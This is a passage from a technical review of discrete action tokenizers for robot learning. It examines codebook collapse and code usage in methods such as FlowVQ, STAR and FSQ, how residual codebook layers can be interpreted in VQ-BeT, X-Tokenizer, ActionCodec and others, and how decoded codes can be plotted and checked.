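The third, FlowVQ, is their own proposal. A small network learns a flow, a smooth mapping from random noise to the current distribution of encoder outputs. FlowVQ spreads 2,048 fixed points through the noise so that each represents about the same share of it, and the flow maps these points into the latent space, where they become the codes. A short clustering step then moves each code towards the centre of its group. On DROID, FlowVQ rebuilt the codebook every 250 training steps, so all the codes moved with the encoder, including those that no chunk had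 chosen.

| Tokenizer | Reconstruction error (× 10⁻⁴) | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| FAST+ | 2.40 | 97.02% |
| Autoencoder with k-means start | 1.88 | 10.89% |
| FlowVQ | 1.71 | 100% |

The k-means codebook started with every code in use, but usage fell to 10.89% during training, or about 223 of 2,048 codes. Starting with full usage evidently wasn't enough to keep most codes in use. Even so, this codebook reconstructed movements more accurately than FAST+, and FlowVQ used nine times as many codes to lower the error by another 9%.

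The comparison with FAST+ doesn't isolate the effect of code usage, because the two methods differ in almost every other respect. Comparing the k-means codebook with FlowVQ is fairer, and in that comparison, the benefit of using every code looks modest. Zeng and Shi tested only reconstruction on DROID and didn't train a policy, so we don't know whether the extra codes would help a policy control a robot.

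Their experiment with crystals shows even more clearly that high usage doesn't always come with good reconstruction. Each tokenizer had 8,192 codes, and the score is the percentage of crystals whose structure survived encoding and decoding. OptVQ, one of the methods they tested, is designed to prevent collapse by spreading each batch of data across the codebook. They ran it with two settings of the parameter that controls this spreading.

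| Tokenizer | Active codes | Crystals that survived |
|---|---|---|
| OptVQ, standard setting | 7,110 | 17.85% |
| OptVQ, changed setting | 1,311 | 53.27% |
| Autoencoder with k-means start | 3,192 | 78.38% |
| FlowVQ | 7,178 | 90.81% |

OptVQ's standard setting and FlowVQ used almost the same number of codes, but OptVQ preserved fewer than a fifth of the crystals, while FlowVQ preserved nine-tenths. OptVQ also improved when most of its codes fell out of use. Evidently, forcing outputs into codes that fit them badly can do more harm than leaving some codes unused. This argument doesn't depend on what the codes describe, so it should apply to robot movements as well as crystals.

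### Does better usage make a better policy?

The best-known evidence that it does comes from Mete and colleagues, who replaced QueST's finite scalar quantization (FSQ) with ordinary vector quantization and a codebook of nearly the same size. Success on LIBERO-90 fell from 88.6% to 81.2%, and success on new tasks with five demonstrations each fell from 68.8% to 62.5%. They attribute the drop to FSQ's better codebook utilization.

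Codebook collapse may well explain the seven-point drop, but the paper reports no usage counts for either version. The swap also replaced a fixed grid with learned vectors and added the losses that train them, and these changes could affect how well the policy learns. Usage counts would help to settle the question. If the vector-quantized version used 900 of its 1,000 codes fairly evenly, for example, collapse could hardly explain the drop.

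Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, do provide counts. STAR is a policy with a two-layer residual codebook, 16 codes per layer and chunks of eight actions. Li and colleagues blame collapse on the straight-through estimator, because it ignores where an output lies in relation to its code. They use an existing technique called the rotation trick instead. In place of the code e_c, the decoder receives

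z̃ = (‖e_c‖ / ‖x‖) R x,

where x is the encoder's output and R is the rotation that turns x to point in the same direction as e_c. The result equals e_c exactly, so the decoder's input doesn't change. But training treats R and the scaling factor as constants and sends the gradient back through them, which rotates the gradient by an angle that depends on x.

For example, suppose two outputs, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), both round to the code (1, 0), and the decoder would do better on both chunks with an input slightly farther from the origin. The straight-through estimator moves both outputs in the same direction, say to (0.9, 0.6) and (0.9, −0.6), so they stay 1.2 apart. The rotation trick moves each output outward along its own direction, to (0.88, 0.66) and (0.88, −0.66), so they end up 1.32 apart. If the decoder would do better with an input nearer the origin, the rotation trick moves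 the two outputs closer together.

Outputs that move apart may end up closer to a different code and bring it into use. The trick doesn't act on dead codes directly, so a dead code stays unused until an output comes near it.

Li and colleagues found that STAR used all 16 codes during training, while a plain vector-quantized autoencoder used 7, or 43.8%. They also describe STAR's usage as more balanced because its codes had a mean frequency of 6.25%, against 14.29% for the active codes of the plain version. But these means are just 1/16 and 1/7, so they depend only on how many codes were used and are not evidence of balance. The mean would also be 6.25% if one code covered 85% of the chunks and the other fifteen covered 1% each, although the perplexity would be only 2.3.

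The count also doesn't show how many of STAR's 256 combinations occur. Li and colleagues show that the layers depend on each other. When the first code is 3, the second is also 3 in 28.6% of cases, compared with the 6.25% expected if codes were used evenly and independently. When the first code is 7, the second is 1 about a fifth of the time and 9 about as often. Some combinations are much more common than others, but these figures don't show how many never occur.

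Another of their measurements fits the explanation that codes fall behind the encoder. On LIBERO-Spatial, the average distance between the plain autoencoder's outputs and their codes grew from about 0.001 to 0.0105 around step 5,300, and was still 0.0094 at the end. In STAR, the distance peaked at 0.004 early on and then fell. On LIBERO-Long, STAR's final distance was 30 times smaller than the plain autoencoder's. Distance in latent space also depends on how far the encoder spreads its outputs, so STAR didn't necessarily reconstruct actions 30 times more accurately.

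The policy's gain was fairly small. STAR averaged 93.6% over the five LIBERO suites with the rotation trick and 91.0% with the straight-through estimator. The difference was 4.6 points on LIBERO-Object and 1.1 points on LIBERO-90. The plain autoencoder in the usage count may not be the tokenizer used for the 91.0% result, but if it is, more than doubling the number of codes in use raised the average by 2.6 points.

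Li and colleagues also attribute STAR's larger lead over VQ-BeT and QueST on complex tasks to codebook collapse in those two policies, but their results don't support this well. QueST averaged 81.5% in their tests, and STAR was 9.5 points ahead even without the rotation trick. They give no usage counts for QueST or VQ-BeT, and QueST uses FSQ, which was designed largely to avoid collapse.

Usage may have mattered so little partly because STAR, like VQ-BeT, adds a continuous offset to the decoded action. Without the offset, average success dropped to 59.0%. A policy that corrects its decoded actions this much may also make up for some missing codes.

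### Enlarging VQ-BeT's codebook and masking dead combinations

If a shortage of codes limited VQ-BeT, a larger codebook should help. Lee and colleagues tried codebooks with 10 to 256 times as many combinations. In another version, they set the probability of dead combinations, those that don't appear in the dataset, to zero.

| Task | Combinations | Original score | Enlarged | Enlarged and masked |
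|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, free choice of goals (out of 4) | 100 → 1,024 | 3.22 | 3.01 | 3.11 |
| Ant, given goals (out of 2) | 100 → 2,304 | 1.72 | 1.75 | 1.81 |
| Kitchen, free choice of tasks (out of 4) | 256 → 4,096 | 3.66 | 3.75 | 3.70 |
| Kitchen, given goals (out of 4) | 256 → 65,536 | 3.78 | 3.61 | 3.56 |
| Push-T, final coverage (out of 1) | 256 → 4,096 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Neither change had a consistent effect on performance. Masking helped slightly on Ant and Push-T and hurt slightly in the kitchen. It did consistently increase the variety of behaviour, which Lee and colleagues measured as the entropy of the order in which the policy completed its tasks. With free choice, masking raised this entropy from 4.24 to 4.32 on Ant and from 3.57 to 3.74 in the kitchen. In the kitchen, the original, smaller codebook had produced more variety than either of these, at 4.07.

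Lee and colleagues don't report how many combinations were dead or how often the unmasked policy chose one, so the result has several possible explanations. The policy may rarely have chosen dead combinations, leaving masking little to remove. Or it may have chosen them often without much harm, because a dead combination with a familiar primary code can decode to something close to a demonstrated movement, and the offset can correct the remaining difference. Lee and colleagues suspect that with a large codebook the policy relies mostly on the primary code, which it still predicted fairly well when its accuracy on full combinations collapsed.

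If the policy never chooses dead combinations, a researcher can leave them out of the dictionary. If it does choose them, the dictionary needs entries for movements that no demonstrator made, which can't be named by looking up examples in the data. A researcher can find out whether the policy chooses them by logging its predicted combinations during rollouts.

### When a tokenizer meets unfamiliar movements

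Usage counts might also help explain why VQ-VLA did much worse on LIBERO-90 when Wang and colleagues trained its tokenizer on ManiSkill alone than when they added data from RLBench. The first tokenizer may have mapped all of LIBERO's movements to a few codes, but Wang and colleagues report no usage counts, and the result could have other causes.

The LIBERO chunks might be assigned many different codes, all of which decode to the wrong movements because the decoder never learned the right ones from ManiSkill. The tokenizer might also reconstruct LIBERO's movements reasonably well, but give similar chunks such different codes that the policy can't learn to predict them.

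Encoding the LIBERO demonstrations with each of the two tokenizers could separate these explanations. Low perplexity would suggest that most of the data maps to a few codes. If perplexity were high but reconstruction error were large, that would suggest the decoder can't produce the movements. If perplexity were high and reconstruction error small, the problem would more likely be in predicting the codes. Until someone runs this test, the result shouldn't count as an example of collapse.

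### How the remedies compare

The remedies differ mainly in what they do with a code that no chunk chooses.

| Remedy | What happens to an unused code |
|---|---|
| Moving averages | It stays put, since there are no new outputs to average |
| k-means start | It begins among the encoder's outputs but can fall behind later |
| Restarts | Training moves it onto a recent encoder output |
| Rotation trick | It stays put until an output moves close to it |
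| FSQ | It remains a fixed grid point and may stay empty |
| FlowVQ | Training recomputes it from the current distribution of outputs |

VQ-BeT uses moving averages, which smooth the updates of active codes but don't revive dead ones. Initializing the codes with k-means keeps them from starting far from any output, but the DROID result shows how completely this benefit can disappear over time.

Restarts address the problem more directly, because they move a dead code back to where the data are. But after a restart, code 11 may stand for an entirely different movement than it did an hour earlier, so labels assigned during training don't carry over from one checkpoint to the next.

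FSQ has no code vectors that could fall behind, and Mete and colleagues chose it partly because it keeps large codebooks in use without such extra steps. But codes in a fixed grid can still stay unused if the encoder's outputs leave their part of the grid empty. Zeng and Shi tested a related method on photographs, using a grid with two levels in each of 14 dimensions, or 16,384 codes. The method used only 0.8% of them, about 131 codes, with a perplexity of about 60.

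Code usage rose to 100% when Zeng and Shi added an entropy term to the loss. This term rewards the encoder for assigning each input clearly to one code while spreading the inputs evenly over all codes. An ordinary learned codebook of the same size used less than 3% of its codes with or without the term.

In its paper's tests, FlowVQ kept every code in use on photographs and on DROID, and it made training about 15% slower in a timing test. But it has not been tested in robot policies. The case for the rotation trick and FSQ is based on measured success rates, though these are less closely linked to code usage than proponents suggest.

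### What usage can tell us about meaning

A dead code has no meaning to discover, because no chunks are assigned to it. The decoder still produces a movement for it, but only by interpolating between codes it was trained on. A researcher should exclude dead codes before calculating, for example, what share of a codebook people can name. Very rare codes call for similar caution, because a name for a code with three chunks is based on only three examples.

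Collapse makes the surviving codes broader. When seven codes cover what sixteen could have, some may merge distinct movements, such as a push and a reach in the same direction. Detecting this requires checking whether the chunks that share a code form one group or several, since the number of codes in use isn't enough to tell. A large group doesn't necessarily mean that movements were merged, because the robot may spend most of its time on one kind of movement.

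For the same reason, a codebook using its codes equally often isn't a sign that the codes are meaningful. In the worked example above, one code covered 70% of the chunks and three covered 10% each. If the data were 70% reaching and 10% each grasping, lifting and placing, that codebook could have one code per skill, which would be ideal for interpretation, even though its utilization is 25% and its perplexity only 2.6.

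A method that aims for equal shares would instead give each of 16 codes about 6.25% of the chunks, so reaching alone would take up about eleven codes, which might differ only in direction or speed. A rare movement, such as closing the gripper, couldn't fill a code by itself. If it made up 1% of the chunks, any code that contained all of it would be at least 84% other movements. Such a codebook may well reconstruct actions more accurately, because it puts its codes where most of the data are. But people inspecting the codes would find many versions of the same reach and perhaps no recognizable grasp.

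## Reading the layers of a residual codebook

Lee and colleagues named VQ-BeT's codes primary and secondary because they read the layers as going from coarse to fine. *X-Tokenizer* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) takes this further by dividing a robot's trajectory into what the robot is doing, such as moving to a cup, and exactly how it moves. The tokenizer is meant to encode what the robot is doing in the first layer and the details of how in the later ones.

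If trained codebooks work this way, they become much easier to label. A researcher could name the 16 primary codes in VQ-BeT's kitchen codebook instead of all 256 combinations, and the 256 first-layer codes in VQ-VLA instead of 4.3 billion combinations.

Residual quantization makes it likely that the first layer removes the most error. But that layer captures the most meaningful differences between movements only if those differences also produce the largest errors, and the method doesn't ensure that they do.

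### Why the first layer gets the largest errors

When each codebook vector sits exactly at the mean of the vectors assigned to it, the squared lengths add up:

E‖x‖² = E‖z₁‖² + E‖x − z₁‖².

Here E is the average over all chunks, x is the encoder's output and z₁ is the first-layer vector. If the first layer accounts for 80% of the average squared length, only 20% is left for all the later layers to encode. Later codes therefore usually make smaller changes to the latent vector.

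Small changes can still matter a great deal. Take chunks of ten actions, each with three position numbers and a gripper command that is +1 for open and −1 for closed. Compare two pairs of chunks:

- Two reaches with an open gripper, whose positions differ by 0.5 in every coordinate at every step. Their absolute difference is 0.5 × 3 × 10 = 15.
- Two identical reaches, except that in one the gripper closes on the last step. Their absolute difference is 2.

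Most people would call the reaches in the first pair the same movement, and would say that the second pair differs because one chunk contains the start of a grasp. The reconstruction loss instead treats the first pair as more different, and so does squared error, at 7.5 against 4 for the second pair. A tokenizer with few first-layer codes would therefore do better to separate the two positions and leave the closing gripper to a later layer, or lose it altogether.

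However, a gripper that stays closed for all ten steps differs from an open one by 20 in absolute terms. So the first layer may well separate carrying an object from moving with an empty gripper, but represent the moment of grasping imprecisely.

This arithmetic is only a rough guide because the rounding happens in the latent space, where the encoder can stretch some differences and shrink others. But if the tokenizer is trained only to reconstruct, the encoder is unlikely to stretch a difference that hardly affects the loss.

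### Do early layers hold the low frequencies?

*FASTer* states the coarse-to-fine reading more specifically, in terms of frequency. Any movement over time can be written as a sum of waves, where low frequencies make up the slow sweep of a reach and high frequencies make up abrupt changes and jitter. According to the paper, residual quantization naturally puts low-frequency components in the early layers and high-frequency leftovers in the later ones.

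The policy's design follows this claim. On LIBERO, FASTer's tokenizer encodes 20 actions with three layers of seven codes each. The policy predicts one full layer per pass, from first to last, so that the broad shape of the movement comes before its corrections.

The first layer plausibly captures mostly slow motion, because slow components account for most of the distance an arm travels and so for most of the initial error. But the quantizer compares latent vectors, not frequencies. The first layer can therefore record a sudden gripper closure if the encoder gives it a large latent difference, and a slow drift of a few millimetres can end up in the last layer because it is small.

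FASTer tests tokenizers with one, two, three and eight layers, and the policies using them succeeded in 93.4, 95.5, 97.9 and 96.6% of LIBERO trials, respectively. Extra layers evidently helped up to a point. However, the ablation doesn't test the assumption that residual quantization puts faster corrections in later layers, because the figures would look the same if those layers held slow corrections.

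A researcher needs only the trained tokenizer to test whether later layers of a residual codebook encode higher frequencies. They can decode each action chunk with one layer, then two, then three, and split the change at each step into frequencies. If each added layer changes mainly higher frequencies than the one before, the claim holds for that tokenizer. But a decoder trained only on the sum of all layers may behave oddly when some are missing.

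### The same later code can have opposite effects

Suppose now that the first layer does capture the main movement. It is tempting to think that a later code then has a small meaning of its own, such as "slightly higher" or "a little faster". A two-dimensional example shows why this need not be so. The decoder's first output is the square of the first latent coordinate, and two motions share a second-layer code:

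| | Motion A | Motion B |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | (3.2, 1.1) | (−2.8, 1.1) |
| First-layer code | (3, 1) | (−3, 1) |
| Remaining error | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.1) |
| Second-layer code | (0.25, 0) | (0.25, 0) |
| Sum | (3.25, 1) | (−2.75, 1) |
| Decoded output, first layer only | 9 | 9 |
| Decoded output, both layers | 10.56 | 7.56 |

The shared code adds 1.56 to motion A and subtracts 1.44 from motion B. If the output were the height of the hand, the code would raise the hand in motion A and lower it in motion B. Its average effect over the two motions is 0.06, which would make the code appear to do almost nothing.

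In general, adding a second-layer vector z₂ changes the decoded movement by ψ(z₁ + z₂) − ψ(z₁), where ψ is the decoder. For a small z₂, this is roughly the decoder's slope at z₁ multiplied by z₂. In the example, the slope is 6 at the first motion's code and −6 at the second's, so the same step of 0.25 has opposite effects. The meaning of a later code therefore depends on the earlier ones, and a label for a secondary code in VQ-BeT should include the primary code it goes with.

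A trained decoder may be nearly linear across the region it uses, in which case a later code has nearly the same effect throughout that region. This is easy to check in VQ-BeT by decoding every combination in use, subtracting the average movement for its primary code, and comparing the remainders for each secondary code across primary codes. If secondary code 5 leaves about the same remainder under every primary code, it can have its own label; otherwise, only the combinations can have labels.

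The dependence between layers also affects how a policy should predict codes. FASTer's policy predicts the earlier codes first and can use them to predict the later ones. VQ-BeT can't do this when it predicts its two layers independently.

### OmniSAT's linear decoder and separate codebooks

*OmniSAT* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tokenizer in which a later code does have a fixed effect. The tokenizer fits a smooth curve, called a B-spline, to each dimension of a movement. A small number of control points determine the curve's shape. The tokenizer quantizes these points in layers, adds up the chosen codebook vectors, and draws the curve from the result.

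A B-spline curve is a linear function of its control points. If the matrix Φ turns control points into a curve, then control points c + d give the curve Φc + Φd. A second-layer code with vector d therefore adds the same curve, Φd, whatever the first layer contributes. A researcher could plot that curve once and use the plot wherever the code appears, and only the purpose of the addition could still vary between demonstrations.

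OmniSAT also directly addresses the gripper problem. Lyu and colleagues split the control points into position, rotation and gripper, and give each group its own codebooks and residual layers. Gripper differences then compete for codes only with each other, however far the arm travels. The design also fixes the role of each group's codes, so there is no need to measure whether, for example, a gripper code moves the arm.

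Lyu and colleagues describe the layers within each group as ordered from coarse to fine. They base this on how residual quantization works, but that guarantees at most an order by size. Part of their training also works against a strict division between coarse and fine layers. To make every layer expressive, they skip each one at random with a probability of 0.1. When the first layer is skipped, the second receives the whole movement instead of what the first left over, so about a tenth of the time its codebook has to describe coarse shapes too. A tokenizer called OAT instead drops only the last codes, which forces the early ones to describe a usable movement by themselves.

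Separate codebooks make each code easier to describe but spread a skill over more codes. For a grasp in OmniSAT, the position codes describe the approach, the rotation codes describe the turn of the wrist, and the gripper codes describe the closure. Finding grasps therefore requires looking for groups of codes that occur together.

FASTer's tokenizer also groups these physical quantities before encoding. But it then passes all the groups through a shared transformer, which can mix them, so a FASTer code doesn't have the same guarantee.

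### Similar movements can have entirely different codes

Even with a linear decoder, residual codes can be a poor guide to which movements are alike. Suppose the latent space is a number line. The first layer has codes at 0 and 1, and the second has codes at −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5. The first layer rounds an encoder output of 0.49 to 0, leaving an error of 0.49, which the second layer rounds to 0.5. It rounds an output of 0.51 to 1, leaving −0.49, which the second layer rounds to −0.5. The two action chunks share no codes, yet both decode from the same point, 0.5, because 0 + 0.5 = 1 − 0.5.

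Reading the layers separately would be very misleading here, because the first-layer codes suggest two kinds of movement and the second-layer codes are as far apart as they can be.

A measure from *ActionCodec*, the overlap rate, shows how often codes change when the movement hardly does. Take two chunks that start one time step apart. If each has 20 actions, they share 19 of them. Write C_t and C_{t+1} for their code sequences, each with n codes, and d_H for the number of positions at which the two sequences differ. Then

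overlap rate = average over t of (1 − d_H(C_t, C_{t+1})/n).

If 4 of 16 codes change from one step to the next, the overlap between the two steps is 75%. A code counts as shared only if it occurs in the same position in both.

ActionCodec trained three tokenizers with different overlap rates and used each with the same small vision-language-action model. All three had a single layer, encoded each chunk as 16 codes from a codebook of 2,048, and used the whole codebook.

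| Overlap rate | Perplexity | Reconstruction error | Success after 500 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 2,016 | 0.020 | 8.2% |
| 40% | 1,583 | 0.029 | 12.4% |
| 70% | 1,290 | 0.028 | 33.4% |

The tokenizer with the most accurate reconstruction and the most even code usage produced the worst policy. This is probably because camera images barely change between time steps, so an unstable tokenizer requires the policy to predict different tokens from nearly identical images.

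According to *ActionCodec*, ordinary residual quantization often pushes the overlap rate below 20%. The number-line example makes a low rate plausible, because a change in the first layer also changes the leftover that every later layer rounds. But the paper's measurements don't illustrate the claim well. The residual tokenizers of VQ-VLA and MiniVLA have overlap rates of 45% and 40%. The only tokenizer in the comparison below 20% is FAST, at 19%, and it has no residual layers.

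The chunk lengths also differ, which makes the figures hard to compare. Consecutive VQ-VLA chunks share only four of their five actions, while consecutive FAST chunks share 19 of 20. This should lower VQ-VLA's overlap, yet its overlap is much higher. The rates also combine all the layers, so they can't show whether instability is concentrated in the later ones. Calculating the overlap separately for each layer would show this for any given tokenizer.

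### Training the first layer before adding the rest

ActionCodec addresses this by training the first layer fully before adding any others. It starts with a single-layer tokenizer, trained with two objectives in addition to reconstruction. One pulls neighbouring chunks from the same demonstration together in the latent space, and the other pulls each chunk towards the wording of its instruction. The single-layer tokenizer reaches an overlap rate of 72%.

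They then freeze the encoder and the first codebook, add residual codebooks for a total depth of three, and train the new codebooks and the decoder to reduce the remaining error. The freeze leaves every chunk's first-layer codes unchanged.

This lets us see how much the first layer can do alone. Most of the ActionCodec policies predict only first-layer codes but use the retrained decoder. The standard policy succeeded in 95.2% of LIBERO trials with the original decoder and 95.5% with the retrained one.

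Two other versions of the policy show what the later codes add. Both use the same kind of extra network to predict codes. One predicts the first layer in a single pass, and the other goes on to predict the later layers:

| LIBERO suite | First layer only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 97.0% | 97.6% |
| Spatial | 95.2% | 97.2% |
| Object | 98.4% | 99.8% |
| Long | 91.6% | 94.8% |
| Average | 95.6% | 97.4% |

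The first layer is clearly enough for most of these tasks, so it must contain a good deal of detail about how exactly to move, as well as what to do. A code that specified only "move to the bowl" would not be enough for the robot to pick the bowl up. The first layer has 16 codes of 11 bits each, so it carries up to 176 bits for 20 actions, or 8.8 bits per action, compared with 6.4 for all four of VQ-VLA's layers together.

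ActionCodec's first layer is coarser than its complete codebook but finer than many other complete codebooks, so "coarse" is a relative term. The paper measures the layer's stability and usefulness for control, but neither measurement shows that a person could name the codes or that a code has the same role in different tasks.

### X-Tokenizer gives the first layer its own objective

Kang and colleagues argue that in ordinary residual quantization, training every layer on the same reconstruction loss drives all layers towards near-uniform code usage and leaves none of them with a distinct, interpretable role. If they are right, the coarse-to-fine reading fails for VQ-BeT and VQ-VLA, whose layers have no separate objectives.

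Their tokenizer, X-Tokenizer, encodes up to 64 time steps as 16 latent vectors and rounds each vector in four layers of 2,048 codes. They trained it on about 2.4 million trajectories from 17 families of robot arm, with three objectives besides reconstruction:

- **Masked prediction.** Training hides 15% of the first-layer codes in a chunk, and a small network has to guess them from the others. This rewards first-layer sequences with regular patterns.
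- **Alignment.** The encoder's output has to match features that a frozen vision-language model computes from the camera images, the instruction and a description of the current step.
- **Next-frame prediction.** A small network has to predict the features of the next camera frame from the quantized chunk.

All the layers train together, although masked prediction begins only after ten passes through the data. In ActionCodec, by contrast, the first layer is complete before the others are added. Only masked prediction specifically targets the first layer. Alignment acts on the encoder's output before any rounding, and next-frame prediction uses the sum of all four layers.

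Code usage does differ by layer in the trained tokenizer:

| Layer | Codes in use | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.4% | 510 |
| 2 | 93.8% | 700 |
| 3 | 99.3% | 828 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 916 |

The first layer relies heavily on a small set of codes, which Kang and colleagues call "motion words", and its code frequencies span four orders of magnitude. Usage becomes more even with each layer, though a perplexity of 916 is still less than half of the 2,048 available codes.

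The pattern seems to depend on the added objectives. With masked prediction but neither image objective, the first layer became more concentrated, but the later layers didn't become ordered. With only the image objectives, the order improved, but the first layer stayed less concentrated than in the full version. This is reasonable evidence that training can give layers different patterns of use.

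Masked prediction rewards sequences that are easy to guess, and a few very common codes are easy to guess whatever they stand for, so their frequency isn't evidence about what they mean. X-Tokenizer encodes displacements from the arm's starting pose, so some of the most common codes could mean that the arm is standing still. Naming the codes would require looking at the chunks assigned to each one.

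Kang and colleagues also added small random noise to the actions and measured the change in the codes by word error rate, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions divided by the length of the original sequence. The rate can exceed 1 when a tokenizer inserts many new codes. At the highest noise level, X-Tokenizer scored 0.526 and FAST scored 1.445. A tokenizer with a single codebook and no layers scored 0.549, so this kind of stability does not require layers.

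They report that most changes occurred in the later layers while first-layer codes stayed largely the same, and they give one chunk as an example. They had hoped for this result, but an ordinary residual codebook might also produce it. Its first layer usually divides the latent space into larger regions, and small noise is less likely to move a vector across a boundary between large regions than between small ones.

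Another experiment bears more directly on what the codes mean. Kang and colleagues replaced the encoder's output with the aligned image and language features, quantized these, and decoded them into a movement. The decoded direction agreed well with the demonstration, with cosine similarities between 0.85 and 0.95, compared with about 0.99 using the encoder's own output. The largest errors came in tasks such as inserting a plug or pressing a button. So the image and language features contain the general direction of the movement, but less of its precise geometry.

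That is close to the distinction between what and how. But the features passed through all four layers, so the result applies to the latent space as a whole. Decoding only their first-layer codes would test whether the first layer stores the direction.

### Better policies despite worse reconstruction

The added objectives made a clear difference to the policy. Kang and colleagues trained several versions of one model on the same robot data, changing only how it handled actions. They scored progress on seven tasks with physical robots, with ten attempts per task, and tested how well the model answered questions by pointing to places in an image.

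| | Reconstruction error | Pointing questions | Progress on robot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAST | 0.01446 | 75.7% | 73.0% |
| Four layers, reconstruction only | 0.00815 | 79.4% | 69.1% |
| X-Tokenizer | 0.01693 | 85.9% | 77.4% |

X-Tokenizer's reconstruction error was 17% higher than FAST's and about twice that of the ordinary residual version, yet its policy did best on both tests. The ordinary residual version had the lowest error of the three but produced the weakest robot policy. X-Tokenizer's lead over FAST was largest on the two long tasks, where its progress was 69.25%, compared with 61.0% for FAST.

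This supports the view that accurate reconstruction isn't enough to make codes useful for training. But the ordinary residual version removes all three added objectives at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gain from the special treatment of the first layer. Most of the gain could come from alignment with images. Ten attempts per task is also a small sample.

These policies predict codes only during training, to shape the model's internal representation. When the robot runs, a separate continuous output produces the movement. Even if the first layer were perfectly readable, an observer could not tell from it which code led to a particular action.

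### Making similar movements have similar codes

ActionCodec and X-Tokenizer both try to improve the codes by shaping the first layer. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ActionPiece*, work on the relations between movements instead. They begin with a weakness of reconstruction losses. Suppose two demonstrations bring the gripper to heights of 20 and 23 mm because the objects differ in size. If the tokenizer's errors are +2 and −2 mm, the decoded heights are 22 and 21 mm. Each error is small, but the adjustment between the demonstrations now points the wrong way. In symbols, with errors eᵢ and eⱼ, the decoded difference is

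x̂ⱼ − x̂ᵢ = (xⱼ − xᵢ) + (eⱼ − eᵢ).

A policy can't fix this by predicting the correct codes, because those codes decode to the wrong adjustment. The error also affects how codes are labelled, since a small difference between two decoded movements may come from the tokenizer rather than the demonstrators.

Lian and colleagues use a measure called physical rank consistency to test how well a tokenizer preserves the relative distances between action chunks. For each chunk, they rank its 32 nearest neighbours by distance before and after reconstruction, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings. The distance is a weighted combination of differences in position, rotation and gripper state. A designer can choose how much a closing gripper counts, whereas in an ordinary reconstruction loss that depends on how the data are scaled. But the distance is averaged over time steps, so a very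 brief closure needs a large weight to stand out.

Their tokenizer, ActionPiece, uses the same distance in training. For each chunk, training selects one physically near chunk and one far chunk, and penalizes the tokenizer unless the near one is also closer in the latent space and has more similar probabilities of being assigned to each code. The comparison below includes a variant that only pulls near neighbours together. LIBERO-Plus changes LIBERO tasks in ways that don't occur in the training data, such as new camera positions, lighting and layouts.

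| | Rank consistency | Squared error (× 10⁻⁴) | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added objectives | 0.902 | 4.06 | 90.9% | 60.4% |
| Near neighbours pulled together | 0.889 | 5.09 | 94.3% | 63.5% |
| ActionPiece | 0.953 | 3.32 | 94.8% | 68.8% |

Unlike X-Tokenizer, ActionPiece improved both reconstruction and policy success, so better-organized codes don't have to be less accurate. But rank consistency is an imperfect predictor of success, since pulling neighbours together raised success while lowering rank consistency. ActionPiece's added objectives also reward only physical similarity, and physically similar actions can serve different purposes.

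The final version of ActionPiece has only one layer, so it provides no evidence about the roles of different layers. It describes eight actions with 16 codes from a single codebook of 512. Lian and colleagues also tried two layers and found that policies performed about as well with either number. Using a single layer avoids the problem of later layers' codes changing their effect depending on the earlier ones. But the decoder still combines all 16 codes to produce a movement, so the effect of one code may depend on the other 15, as it can in QueST.

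## What decoded codes and embedding plots can and cannot show

Decoding turns a code back into a movement that a researcher can plot, compare with the demonstrations, or play on a robot. Lee et al. and Mete et al. each published a plot of what their tokenizer had learned, and both are easy to over-interpret. Simpler plots, made one step at a time, help show what the published ones leave out.

### Plotting one decoded movement

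The researcher first chooses a full code combination that occurs in the data, or a full sequence for QueST, and decodes it. The researcher then undoes any scaling the tokenizer applied to the actions and plots the result. If the actions are absolute poses, the decoded positions already form a path. If they are displacements, the path is their running total, so steps of 1, 1 and 2 cm to the right put the gripper 1, 2 and 4 cm from its starting point.

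Rotation and gripper commands need their own plots against time, because a plotted path through space shows only position. The path looks the same whether or not the gripper closes on the last step, even though that closing may be the only thing that makes the movement a grasp.

This plot shows what the decoder outputs for the chosen codes. It doesn't show how many action chunks share those codes or whether any of those chunks look like the plotted line.

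### Overlaying the real chunks

The second step is to draw the real chunks with that combination on the same axes, along with a band that contains, say, the middle 80% of them at each time step. For displacements, all the paths should start from the same point.

The chunks should come from many demonstrations. Consecutive chunks share most of their actions, so twenty in a row from one recording will look alike whatever the tokenizer has learned. The number of demonstrations is worth printing next to the number of chunks.

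A narrow band of lines is good evidence that the code combination stands for one kind of motion. If the lines form two bundles, the combination mixes two kinds of motion, and the near-median output of VQ-BeT and QueST can hide this mixture.

One can also summarize all the overlays in one number, the share of variation that the codes explain:

1 − (average squared distance from a chunk to the mean of its group) / (average squared distance from a chunk to the overall mean).

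If the two averages are 2 and 10, the codes explain 80%. But this share rises with the number of groups and reaches 100% when every chunk has its own group. A fair comparison is k-means on the raw chunks with the same number of groups. If k-means explains just as much, the codebook hasn't found tighter groups of movements than ordinary clustering would, though it may still be useful to a policy.

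### Changing one code and holding the others

For VQ-BeT, a researcher can draw a grid of small plots with one row for each primary code and one column for each secondary code. If moving from column 4 to column 5 changes the movement in the same way in every row, the secondary codes have stable effects. A single row can't show this, because a secondary code's effect can depend on the primary code. Shading the dead combinations shows which plots correspond to movements in the data.

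For QueST, the researcher should replace one code in a real sequence with another that occurs in the same position elsewhere in the data. An arbitrary replacement can produce a sequence unlike any the decoder saw in training, and a strange movement is then weak evidence of what the code does.

Because only one code changes, any difference between the two decoded movements must come from that code. This is stronger evidence about the decoder than a plot of which codes and movements occur together, but the difference may not reach the robot. In VQ-BeT, for example, the offset added to the decoded action could cancel it.

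### Replaying the movement from several poses

A plot also leaves out the robot's surroundings and starting pose. In a simulator, a researcher can save a dozen states from different demonstrations, reset the robot to each, and send it the same decoded commands.

Suppose a code decodes to an absolute target 50 cm along the table. The gripper moves right if it starts at 30 cm and left if it starts at 70 cm. Someone who saw only the replay from 30 cm might call the code "move right", though "go to the middle" would be a better label. If the action is instead a displacement relative to the gripper's own axes, its direction turns with the wrist, so "forward" can mean down towards the table in one pose and across it in another.

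What an action does also depends on contact. The command "down 5 cm" lowers an empty gripper in mid-air, but presses it against the table if it is already touching the table. Closing the gripper is a grasp only when there is something between the fingers.

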